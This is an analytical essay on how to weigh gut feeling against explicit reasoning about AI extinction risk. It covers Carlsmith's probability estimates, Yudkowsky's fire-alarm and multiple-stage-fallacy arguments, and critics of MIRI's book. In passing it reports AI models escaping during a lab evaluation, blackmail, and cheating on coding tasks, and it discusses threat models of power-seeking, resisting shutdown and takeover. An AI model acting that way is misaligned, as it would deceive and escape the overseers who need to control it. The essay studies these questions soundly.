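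People can check some parts of the doom argument, such as its claims about what training does to a model, but they can't test the claim about extinction. A feeling that the whole argument is wrong has no parts to check. Gendlin's practice could help here, because a person who keeps looking for words that fit her unease may end up with an objection to a particular step, which somebody else can then examine.

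### Where the feeling comes from

Valentine, who goes by that name on LessWrong, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality and left in 2018. He says he realized in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". His career fits the description of a post-rationalist, though his profile doesn't use the term, and he distrusts the emotions behind the doom argument.

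In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), Valentine grants that some of the logic is sound and that there is a real concern, but he thinks the desperate tone is "something else". His parents remember warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and his father thinks people project their fear of their own death onto the world. Valentine suspects an earlier cause. Many very clever people may have suffered some distress as infants, before they had words or even a sense of time, and it may still affect how the whole world looks to them. In his account, they express this distress by describing the horror of AI to one another. Agreement feels a little like being heard, but it doesn't comfort them, so their descriptions become more extreme.

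Valentine stresses that he isn't sure this is happening. His most convincing evidence is about himself. At a retreat, he thinks in 2015, he was explaining to a facilitator that humanity seemed to be ignoring its real problems. The facilitator said he didn't understand everything but Valentine seemed upset, and offered him a hug. Valentine didn't think being upset mattered, but he accepted the hug and started crying.

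The facilitator had noticed something that Valentine had missed despite all his reasoning. This is a good example of the perceptiveness that post-rationalists value, and it met the two conditions, since people get a lot of practice at telling when someone is upset. But the facilitator had perceived a fact about Valentine, which had no bearing on whether humanity was ignoring its problems.

A critic of another essay by Valentine agreed that he had identified a real problem affecting many people, but objected that it wasn't the only thing going on. The critic wrote that some people don't have those flaws. If calm people reach the same conclusion as frightened ones, fear can't fully explain it.

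In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine proposes that LessWrong stop and seriously reconsider its focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in 2025. The first commenter rejected the date, saying that most people they knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so those people didn't expect anything particularly terrible by 2028.

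A later date would not entirely fix the test. Whether childhood distress drives the alarm or MIRI is right, people will sound more and more alarmed while no catastrophe happens. The difference is that if MIRI is right, a catastrophe will eventually happen. Valentine partly recognizes the problem and asks readers what they would expect to see if trauma had distorted the predictions in *AI 2027*.

His kind of explanation also applies to people who aren't worried. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) is by someone who makes videos for an AI safety organization. The author found Yudkowsky's case intellectually convincing in 2022, but it "didn't feel that real". Later they put the chance of doom at 5 to 15%, "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way", and found *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* increasingly silly. The author now attributes this calm to a lack of technical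 understanding and a wish for an emotionally tolerable position.

The author's intuition favoured scepticism until the summer of 2026, when it shifted to alarm after the Hugging Face break-in. The author now thinks serious loss of control is the default outcome unless society responds, though such a response is probably more likely than not. The author says the vividness of the incident removed a "protective emotional buffer". Anyone who treats gut feeling as a guide to superintelligence needs to explain which of these feelings to trust, and why.

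### Accepting an argument without feeling it

This gap between what people say they believe and what they feel is common among those who work on AI risk. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risk, described his own case in May 2023. He imagined charred cities and poisoned ash when he thought about nuclear war, but for AI he tried to imagine tiny robots and wasn't good at it. He once asked someone at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute how to picture an AI killing people, and the answer was "whirling knives".

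Many of the people Carlsmith met had been convinced by the argument but still expected life to go on as normal. He used to think this was an important signal, and that people who didn't believe the conclusion at a gut level should perhaps be more sceptical of it. He now gives his own gut scepticism less weight.

One of his reasons is that people have the same difficulty with things that are certainly real. Everyone knows they will die, but many people feel it only when a doctor shows them a scan. Young men who set off for war may sincerely expect the trenches to be unpleasant and still be shocked. Carlsmith quotes the AI researcher Katja Grace, who says that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935. People would feel little about a distant, unfamiliar danger whether or not it was real, so their lack of feeling is very weak evidence against it.

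He has also noticed his feelings lagging behind what he knew. He had expected language models to improve quickly, and they did, but the latest ones still startled him when he used them. People shouldn't be very alarmed when something they confidently predicted happens.

Carlsmith makes this precise with an example. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that a future model will be "scary smart". If it is, you would put the probability of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your probability today should then be

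0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

Someone who puts the risk at 10% today because the danger feels remote, but who would put it at 50% after meeting the model she expects to meet, is inconsistent. To be consistent, a person can give at most a 1 in *x* chance that their probability will later become *x* times as large. A rise from 10% to 50% is a factor of five, so she should give it at most a 20% chance, but she gives it at least 80%.

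Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. He had published a report that put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that advanced, agentic AI would exist by then at 65%. These figures imply that the chance of doom if such AI exists is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 8%. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant, and he decided that 5% was too low.

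Carlsmith still uses his gut as evidence, but he gives less weight to how he feels now and more to how he expects to feel later. A critic could object that he listens to his feelings only when they agree with the argument. Carlsmith answers that his future self will have seen much more, and that he would also defer to that self if it turned out to be less afraid.

But Carlsmith admits that fear at close range can mislead people too. Someone with a phobia of flying knows she will feel doomed once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate of a crash in advance. We can be sure she is wrong because so many flights have landed safely. There is no such record for superintelligence, so nobody can show whether dread at the sight of a powerful AI would be more like the phobia or the soldier's shock at the trenches, and Carlsmith says this is a judgment call.

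Some people treat a lack of feeling about AI doom as information, and in a sense they are right. Carlsmith thinks that anyone who claims to believe something without feeling it or acting on it should stop and wonder. *Varieties of doom* describes how its author used to tell people in private that his probability of doom was 12%, although the phrase "didn't feel like it mapped to any specific belief in my head". To him, "doom" ran together several different ideas. If he felt little when he gave the number, it was because he had no definite outcome to imagine. A missing feeling of this kind shows that a person doesn't yet know what she believes. She can work out which outcomes she means, but she shouldn't conclude from the missing feeling that they won't happen.

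The video maker's change of mind passes Carlsmith's test better than Carlsmith's own surprise at language models did. While working on the video about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the video maker had called the idea that an AI might escape during a laboratory evaluation "a ridiculous notion". Then AI models did almost exactly that. People who thought such an event ridiculous should change their minds when it happens, and they have more reason to than someone who expected it. The incident finally gave the video maker's intuition some feedback, though only about how AI behaves in tests. The video maker reports feeling frightened and "still basically in denial" about the worst outcomes.

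## The rationalist case for reasoning explicitly about AI

People develop intuitions through practice and customs over generations, and they have had no experience with superintelligence from which to develop either. Intuitions formed under past conditions can also still feel right after those conditions change. Rationalists conclude that people should work out what superintelligence might do from premises they can state. They claim only that this is better than the alternatives, not that people reason well about new things.

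Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* gives examples of leading experts who thought a technology was distant or unlikely shortly before they helped create it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

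When MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the essay, many AI researchers were saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities, was decades away. Yudkowsky thought they were judging by how hard AGI would feel to build with the tools they had. But by his estimate, one graduate student could by then do in a week anything the whole field could have done with neural networks five years earlier. Leading researchers would never feel the work getting easier, because companies pay them to do whatever is still difficult.

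Yudkowsky chose cases in which the expert was wrong. He admits that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years, so an expert's sense of difficulty is weak evidence of timing in either direction. His argument therefore doesn't support a feeling that AGI is close. It is also hard to reconcile with MIRI's later forecast of two decades at most, since Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that confident predictions are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead.

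### The birds in the oil ponds

Feelings also respond very little to the number of lives at stake. Rationalists usually illustrate this with a survey by Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), reported in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. It asked people in two shopping malls what they would pay for a rule requiring wire nets over ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States, where more than 100,000 migrating waterfowl died each year. The three versions of the questionnaire differed only in how many deaths the nets would prevent each year. Yudkowsky's *Scope Insensitivity* gives the results as $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

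One explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird covered in oil, however many birds are at stake, and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. Another is that they are paying for the satisfaction of having done their duty, and the amount they will pay for that doesn't depend on the number of birds. People respond similarly when human lives are at risk. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, researchers made the stated risk of death 600 times higher, and the amount people offered to avoid it rose from $3.78 to $15.23, about four times as much.

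Exxon hired the team for the bird study after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it expected the government to use a similar survey to put a price on the damage. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, writes that Exxon did not influence the work, but that the team was acutely aware it might end up in court. The team excluded 350 of the 1,205 questionnaires, mostly because people gave no number.

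Carson (2012) defends such surveys in *Contingent Valuation*, though he also had an interest, having worked on the one that Alaska commissioned after the spill. He says a good survey is nothing like asking people in a shopping mall what they would pay to save a sea otter. A government panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow cautiously supported such surveys. So the flat results may partly reflect how the team asked the question.

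A LessWrong reader raised a different objection. Someone who would pay $100 to save ten swans cannot pay $1 million to save 100,000, however much she cares. This is a good reason for offers not to rise in proportion to the number of birds, but it doesn't explain why ten times as many birds brought in $2 less. (Nobody in the study contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one number.)

If feelings work like this, a person's dread of an AI disaster may be about the same whether she imagines a million deaths or eight billion. She has to compare the numbers to see that the second death toll is 8,000 times the first. But the bird study is relevant only to how bad an outcome would be, and gives her no reason to think the outcome is likely.

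### Smoke and fire alarms

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time. But five out of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough, and a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks each student was trying to look calm while checking whether the others were worried, and so saw other people looking calm.

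A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky predicts that nothing will play this role for AGI. People will be able to argue about every sign, as they did when a computer beat the world chess champion and chess turned out to need less general intelligence than they had thought. So anyone who waits for the danger to feel real will probably wait too long.

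He proposes a test for people who think there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years but find this too uncertain to act on. They should imagine that everyone else gives the same estimate and agrees on what to do about it. If acting would then feel fine, their hesitation was about other people and not about AGI. He had seen the same hesitation in MIRI's early fundraising, when people who planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later. He suggests that anyone who means to work on AI safety later should spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they can, and then publish it.

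Part of the prediction now looks wrong. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be an AGI, so this sign could not come early enough to help. ChatGPT seemed smart to many people, and a commenter on the essay asked whether it was therefore an AGI. Whatever the answer, ChatGPT was a very public sign, and it came while there was still time to act. But he was right in his main prediction, that such a sign would not produce agreement.

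Another reader pointed out that people leave a building when the alarm rings partly because their schools drilled them to. If so, people could pick a sign in advance and practise reacting to it. Yudkowsky had already argued in the essay that no two people would pick the same sign, and that a sensible person would start work now anyway.

The essay doesn't show that there is a fire. As a third reader said, there is no fire alarm for an alien invasion either. Yudkowsky gives a good reason not to wait for everyone to agree once you have grounds for worry, but those grounds have to come from somewhere else.

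### The first weeks of Covid

The usual real-life example is the start of the Covid pandemic. A LessWrong reader, commenting on *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, recalls how hard it was to persuade people even to stock up on supplies in late February and early March 2020, a few weeks before the public noticed that anything was happening. The reader also recalls that LessWrong accepted that the virus spread through the air well before the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did.

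Feelings could mislead people here. Suppose a city has 100 cases and the number doubles every three days. The streets look normal on the first day, but a month later the number has doubled ten times, to 100 × 2¹⁰, or about 100,000.

This is one person's recollection, and people remember the warnings that came true. Covid was also an easier case for explicit reasoning than AI is, because officials were counting infections and there were records of earlier epidemics. The CDC reasoned explicitly too, so if it was slow, its explicit reasoning was worse than another group's.

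The reader's other example is more encouraging. Programmers could have foreseen in the 1960s that many computers would mishandle the year 2000. They did most of the repairs in 1999 but finished in time. Someone else mentioned acid rain and the ozone hole, which governments dealt with although neither came with a deadline. The reader accepted both as counterexamples but noted that acid rain came with photographs of dead lakes, for which superintelligence has no equivalent, and that the ozone hole involved the words "radiation" and "cancer".

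### Arguments that other people can check

Rationalists also prefer written arguments because, as with the bat and ball, a stranger can find the mistake.

Yudkowsky once tried to turn a hunch into a testable prediction. Members of a panel of famous AI researchers had mostly been agreeing that AGI was very far off, so he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years. After a silence, one suggested putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. Another named Winograd schemas, a test of language understanding on which programs scored 50 to 60%, and predicted that they would not reach 80 to 90%. Within about six weeks, a paper reported scores of up to 70%. The prediction had not failed when Yudkowsky wrote, but it was at least specific enough that later results could prove it wrong.

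Writing down a number isn't enough, however. He also cites a survey of 352 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. When the question was about every *task*, the answer was 44 years. The people asked about occupations had first considered a series of particular jobs, which may explain some of the gap. The researchers gave explicit answers, but probably didn't do much reasoning to reach them.

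The debate over MIRI's comparison of training to evolution is a good example of how explicit arguments can be checked. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that evolution can only alter the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think training is more like upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very likely think so too.

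A reader on the EA Forum answered that developers do not set the network's connections themselves. They choose a way of scoring the network's output and a simple rule for updating the connections, and both would easily fit into DNA. The two sides arrived, by argument rather than by reporting how worried they felt, at a question researchers can test with experiments, which is how much control a simple rule gives over a complicated network.

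Still, readers who share a false premise can check an argument many times without noticing that the premise is false. Even a perfect check of the reasoning does not show whether the premises are true.

### What rationalists warn themselves about

Rationalists distrust arguments too, including their own. In 2007 Yudkowsky described an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A clever arguer sells his services to the owner of one box, writes at the bottom of a page that this box has the diamond, and then fills the space above with reasons. Every reason may be true, but he would have found reasons for the other box if its owner had paid more. Yudkowsky worries that people mislead themselves in the same way, by choosing a conclusion first and then looking for reasons to support it.

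His essay "Ethical Injunctions" (2008) recommends that people keep some rules about how to act even when they seem to have a good argument for an exception. One example is the rule against robbing a bank to give the money to charity. Someone who concludes that they should do it is much more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a real exception.

Yudkowsky concedes a good deal to the post-rationalists by defending such injunctions. His reasoning is close to Alexander's reason for ignoring brilliant theories about the Bronze Age, and there is no formula for deciding when an argument has become too clever. But an injunction limits what a person does, and she can follow it whatever she believes about AI. Yudkowsky also gives reasons for having such rules, which other people can dispute, and he does not concede that a feeling should normally override an argument.

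Yudkowsky does use feelings as a prompt. Suppose we knew that aliens would land in thirty years, and somebody casually said there was nothing to be done yet. Borrowing a phrase from the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky says this person is "missing a mood", because anyone who had really looked for something useful to do and found nothing would be alarmed. He recommends spending two hours, or at least five minutes, looking for something.

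Readers can also test MIRI against the story about the boxes. Yudkowsky originally hoped to build a self-improving AI himself, so he did not start from his present conclusion. But he has now defended it for almost two decades, and anyone who writes a book to persuade the public will choose evidence that supports their case. A reader can correct for this by reading the critics, provided she remembers that they may also have an interest in their conclusion. Barnett and his co-authors founded an AI company, Mechanize, and their essay begins by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world.

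### How critics received the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should demonstrate the value of the explicit reasoning that rationalists defend, but Barnett and colleagues complain that it offers parables where it needs evidence. The chapter on why training produces the wrong goals includes a conversation of about 800 words between two alien creatures and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company whose AI is called Mink. They found "effectively zero empirical research" in the chapter. They say that a theory that makes no predictions about earlier systems is unfalsifiable in practice, though they do not demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof.

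In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad AI behaviour as evidence. For example, one model resorted to blackmail, another regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots drove users into delusion. They say these cases fit the theory that AIs have "alien drives" much better than the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are perfectly human, and rare.

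They have a point about the word "alien", but the doom argument does not depend on it. One of their readers remarked that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. Another replied, fairly, that this was no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The list shows that developers have not reliably got the behaviour they wanted, which is far from showing that everyone will die.

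The critics' own evidence is that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. The supplement already addresses this point, calling language models "noisy sources of evidence" because companies trained them until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone.

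Yudkowsky and Soares have the better of this exchange. If training makes an AI sound friendly whatever its goals are, then

P(sounds friendly | good goals) ≈ P(sounds friendly | bad goals),

and its friendliness is hardly evidence at all. Nobody trained the colleague by rewarding every display of kindness. Bad behaviour is more informative, because it appeared although developers were trying to prevent it. But friendly *actions* in situations that the developers did not train for should count for something, and the critics say these happen every day.

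The two sides also disagree about whether developers will get only one try. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others. They compare such AIs to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which cannot take over the world. Developers would find and fix problems during this period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The supplement compares AIs to dragons and argues that it doesn't matter how slowly they grow up, because the adults will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". This assumes that nothing people teach a young dragon lasts, which is the point in dispute.

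The reviewer in The Argument has a different complaint. The reviewer, who has argued with Yudkowsky for years and agrees with about half of the book, was exasperated at having to "reconstruct half its argument" and found it even worse to have to search the online notes for a missing step. The reviewer concedes in a footnote that the step was usually there, but few readers will look for it.

Being a parent had already convinced the reviewer that a superintelligence could outwit people. Young children are astounded when an adult sees a puddle of superglue on the floor and glue all over their hands and works out what happened. The reviewer prefers this intuition to the book's comparisons with armies and animals, but it comes from long practice with five-year-olds, not with AI.

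A lay reader from rural Spain wrote the semi-outsider review and found the reasoning hard to trust. The reader mistrusts "long chains of hypotheticals" and found it suspiciously convenient that the danger was one nobody can test, see into or undo. Because of these doubts, the reader lowered their estimate of the risk to about 1 in 5, which they still call "absurdly high".

### Too much explicit reasoning, or too little

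Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of long chains of abstract reasoning and of failing to lay out their premises. The second charge is more serious. A parable depends on readers reacting to an imaginary case and then applying that reaction to the real one. So at several of the points where readers disagree most, Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on the intuitions that rationalists say are no guide to superintelligence. It needed more explicit reasoning there, as well as more evidence.

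MIRI's earlier essay, *The Problem*, does better on the premise that a superintelligence would have long-term goals. MIRI argues that completing long projects in a surprising world requires both the skill to get around obstacles and a disposition to keep going. MIRI thinks this is why ChatGPT seemed to have no goals and was bad at long projects. If that is right, AI systems should become more tenacious as they get better at long tasks, and MIRI says this had already happened with o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. This is the kind of prediction about existing systems that Barnett and colleagues say the theory lacks.

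MIRI wrote out the step from persistence at a task to resisting shutdown, so critics can also see where it might fail. Stockfish keeps searching for the best move throughout a chess game, but it does nothing to stop anyone from closing the program. A persistent AI would resist shutdown only if it also treated the people around it as part of the problem it was solving. Researchers can test whether systems start to do this as their tasks get longer.

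## Whether a longer argument is a weaker one

Writing out the steps of an argument shows critics where it might fail, but it also lets them count the steps. The lay reader from rural Spain was not alone in mistrusting "long chains of hypotheticals", and simple arithmetic seems to justify the mistrust. If a conclusion needs A, B and C to be true, then

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

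where P(B | A) is the probability of B if A is true. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of being true given the steps before it. The chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so someone could reasonably believe each step and still bet against all ten together. Adding a step can never raise the total, for the same reason that a jazz-playing accountant is never more probable than a jazz player.

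Both sides accept this rule, but they disagree about whether people can supply the numbers it requires and whether the AI doom argument has this form.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) uses the rule in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to reach the 5% estimate that he later decided was too low. He splits the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

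| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
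| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total most. Carlsmith expects that fully controlling an AI's goals will be very hard. He is less sure how hard it will be to build one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and he thinks companies will have reasons not to release a system they distrust. As for humanity losing power, he points out that a $1 trillion disaster, only about six times as costly as Hurricane Katrina, would still be a long way from AI taking over the world.

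He asks readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Small changes to the premises would have been enough to do this. Raising the 65% estimates to 75%, the 80% estimate to 92% and the 40% estimates to 46% doubles the final probability, and few people can tell whether they are 40% or 46% sure of something.

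### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky says he has never reasoned this way and recommends that nobody else do so. He thinks people can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into stages and giving each stage too low a probability, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site he helped to create, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each and so at most 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

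Silver's 2% may have been a reasonable forecast in August, as Arbital concedes, because improbable things sometimes happen. The more likely mistake was treating the stages like independent coin tosses. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that there was a 90% chance that Trump was a novelty candidate who would pass each stage half the time, and a 10% chance that he was a strong candidate who would pass each stage 90% of the time. Because strong candidates are much more likely to survive four stages, the chance that he was strong would have risen from 10% to 54% by March, and his chance of passing the last two stages would have been 55%. Even in August, his chance of passing all six would have been about 7%, more than four times what six coin tosses give.

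The product rule gives the right answer if the forecaster puts in the right conditional probabilities. But forecasters struggle to imagine in August how much four surprises would change their minds by March. People also feel overconfident when they give a probability near 100%. Someone who never goes above 90% on any step will give at most 35% to a near certainty that a critic has divided into ten steps, and a critic who wants a low answer can add more steps.

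Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's calculation of the odds that cryonics would work, meaning that future doctors could revive someone frozen after death. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made every guess conditional on the earlier ones, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He admitted that his first attempt had so many "other" categories that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure. He still defended the method, saying that businesses often use it to predict how many people who hear about a product will end up buying it, and that it works much better than guessing the total directly.

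Kaufman's example is a good defence of the method when people can count how many customers got through each stage last month, because they then learn whether their estimates are too low. Nobody has such counts for the stages of an AI takeover.

### Whether the number of steps explains the disagreement

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares says he thinks Carlsmith committed the multiple-stage fallacy. He observes that a person who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%. Six such steps multiply to about 1.6%, and three to 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these figures, so Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

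His own numbers suggest that the method matters less than he fears. Carlsmith's appendix has a version of the argument with three premises, to which Carlsmith gives 65%, 35% and 20%, again about 5% in total. Soares gives the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% in total. For the six-premise version, he quickly chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Doubling the number of steps lowered his answer by 8 percentage points, but he and Carlsmith were more than 60 points apart on either version. (Carlsmith's two totals agree because he adjusted them to be consistent, so they are not much of a test.)

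Soares and Carlsmith disagree mostly about AI and governments. Soares thinks few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so the world is unlikely to get a warning of that size. He also expects people to waste any warning they do get, citing the response to Covid. Carlsmith replies that he can readily imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres if an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it.

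They agree that a common cause can link the steps, as Trump's strength did. Carlsmith looked for one in the AI case and suggested a very rapid increase in AI's abilities, a generally incompetent civilization, or "Eliezer is right about stuff in general". But he doubts that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with when powerful AI arrives or how well people respond to it. Some claims do depend on several unrelated things. His example is the prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He says it takes "discriminating taste" to divide an argument into steps without making it look more or less like that prediction than it is. This fits Chapman's view, since no formula supplies that taste.

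### More than one route

Soares and Yudkowsky also object that a chain of steps describes only one way to reach the conclusion. Suppose there are five independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 10% chance. The chance that none happens is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of at least one is 41%. A critic who refuted one of the five would lower that chance only to 34%.

This calculation depends heavily on the routes being independent. If the main difficulty in all five were that an AI had to copy itself without anyone noticing, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the total might be little more than 10%. People can also misuse a list of routes, just as they can misuse a list of steps. Someone who gives each of twenty unlikely disasters a 5% chance will calculate a 64% chance that at least one happens, but they may have chosen 5% only because anything lower felt too small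 to be credible.

Carlsmith accepts that his 5% is a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some of his six premises are false. Someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, for example, or release one by accident. He would add only a percentage point or two for such cases, since nearly every AI takeover scenario involves most of his premises.

Soares proposes a better check: writing out what survival requires as well. In his illustration, humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare (50%), an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy (75%) and competent researchers who take it seriously (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objects that people might survive without all three, and Soares had made the same kind of objection to Carlsmith's list. But anyone who finds both lists reasonable has given catastrophe 5% and survival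 22.5%. The two should add up to roughly 100%, so at least one list has to change.

The check is also useful against MIRI's argument that developers must solve the important problems on the first critical attempt. If developers have a 95% chance of solving each of twenty such problems, and the problems are independent, their chance of solving all twenty is only 36%. That chance could be close to 95% if one good method would solve nearly all of them. So pessimists can also commit the multiple-stage fallacy, by dividing survival into many steps and treating the steps as independent.

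### When the argument itself may be unsound

Even a careful calculation can rest on a mistake that its author has not noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem because some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the world. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument about it is sound, then

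P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose the report has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and the chance of catastrophe if it is wrong is also one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure. One in a thousand is not a harsh estimate of how often experts go wrong. Ord and colleagues cite research that found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

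Doubt raises the estimate in the collider example because the published risk is so tiny. As they point out, doubt lowers an extremely high estimate for the same reason. Suppose someone thinks the doom argument would make catastrophe 90% likely if it were sound, gives it only a 30% chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 1%. Then

P(X) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7 ≈ 0.28.

She thinks the argument is probably wrong, but still ends up with a risk of more than one in four. To get below 5% with the same other numbers, she would have to be more than 95% confident that it is unsound. A general mistrust of long arguments doesn't justify that much confidence, so she would need to know of a specific flaw in this one.

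The formula is just as awkward for people who are nearly certain of doom. Suppose a proponent thinks that the argument, if sound, makes extinction 99% likely, and admits a 20% chance that it is unsound. To reach MIRI's 90%, he must also believe that extinction is about 54% likely even if the argument fails. He may have other grounds for believing that, but they can't come from the failed argument. Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument reduces this kind of doubt, but two arguments that both assume AI will pursue long-term goals are not independent.

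P(X | not A) is usually the hardest number to estimate, because it covers every way the argument could be wrong. It is also easy to count the same doubt twice. Carlsmith's 5% already allows for the possibility that each premise is false. He also tried to allow for some general doubts, such as his feeling that the whole picture was "a very specific way things could go" and that visions of the future like it are usually wrong. Multiplying his 5% by 0.3 because the premises seem doubtful would repeat most of a deduction he had already made.

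### Words that change meaning between steps

These calculations all assume that each word keeps its meaning from one step to the next. In an old example, feathers are light, and what is light cannot be dark, so feathers cannot be dark. Each premise is true if "light" is read in the sense that suits it, so a careless reader would multiply 1 by 1 and be certain of a false conclusion. The argument is also very short, so counting its steps would not expose the problem.

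The complaint here is that a word has two meanings and the argument needs both, whereas Rao thinks "superintelligence" has no definite meaning. The people who have made this complaint most forcefully come from effective altruism and AI research and are not post-rationalists.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, traces the problem to the term "goal-directed". One step of the argument is that companies will want goal-directed AI because it is useful, and a later step is that goal-directed AI will try to control everything. The later step is plausible for a utility maximizer, a system that always does whatever scores highest on one fixed measure of how good outcomes are. Such a system has a reason to acquire almost any resource. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, red cubes could satisfy both, but the two people will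 still fight over the energy to make them.

Useful systems may have goals only in a weaker sense. Grace imagines improving a thermostat until it opens and closes the windows, then until it upgrades the house and pays for research, and eventually until it builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68°F. A customer might want the version that controls the windows but not the one that builds a mining empire. Grace also imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules. It would reliably tidy the house in familiar conditions, but it would not look for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in it would push it to become more single-minded.

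She adds that if utility maximizers are as dangerous as the argument implies, customers have a reason to avoid them. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. But some of the harm would fall on people other than the customer, as she acknowledges, so companies may still build systems with more independence than is good for everyone else.

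MIRI tries to connect the two senses with its argument about long projects. That is the right kind of reply, but it is still an open question whether persistence leads to resisting shutdown.

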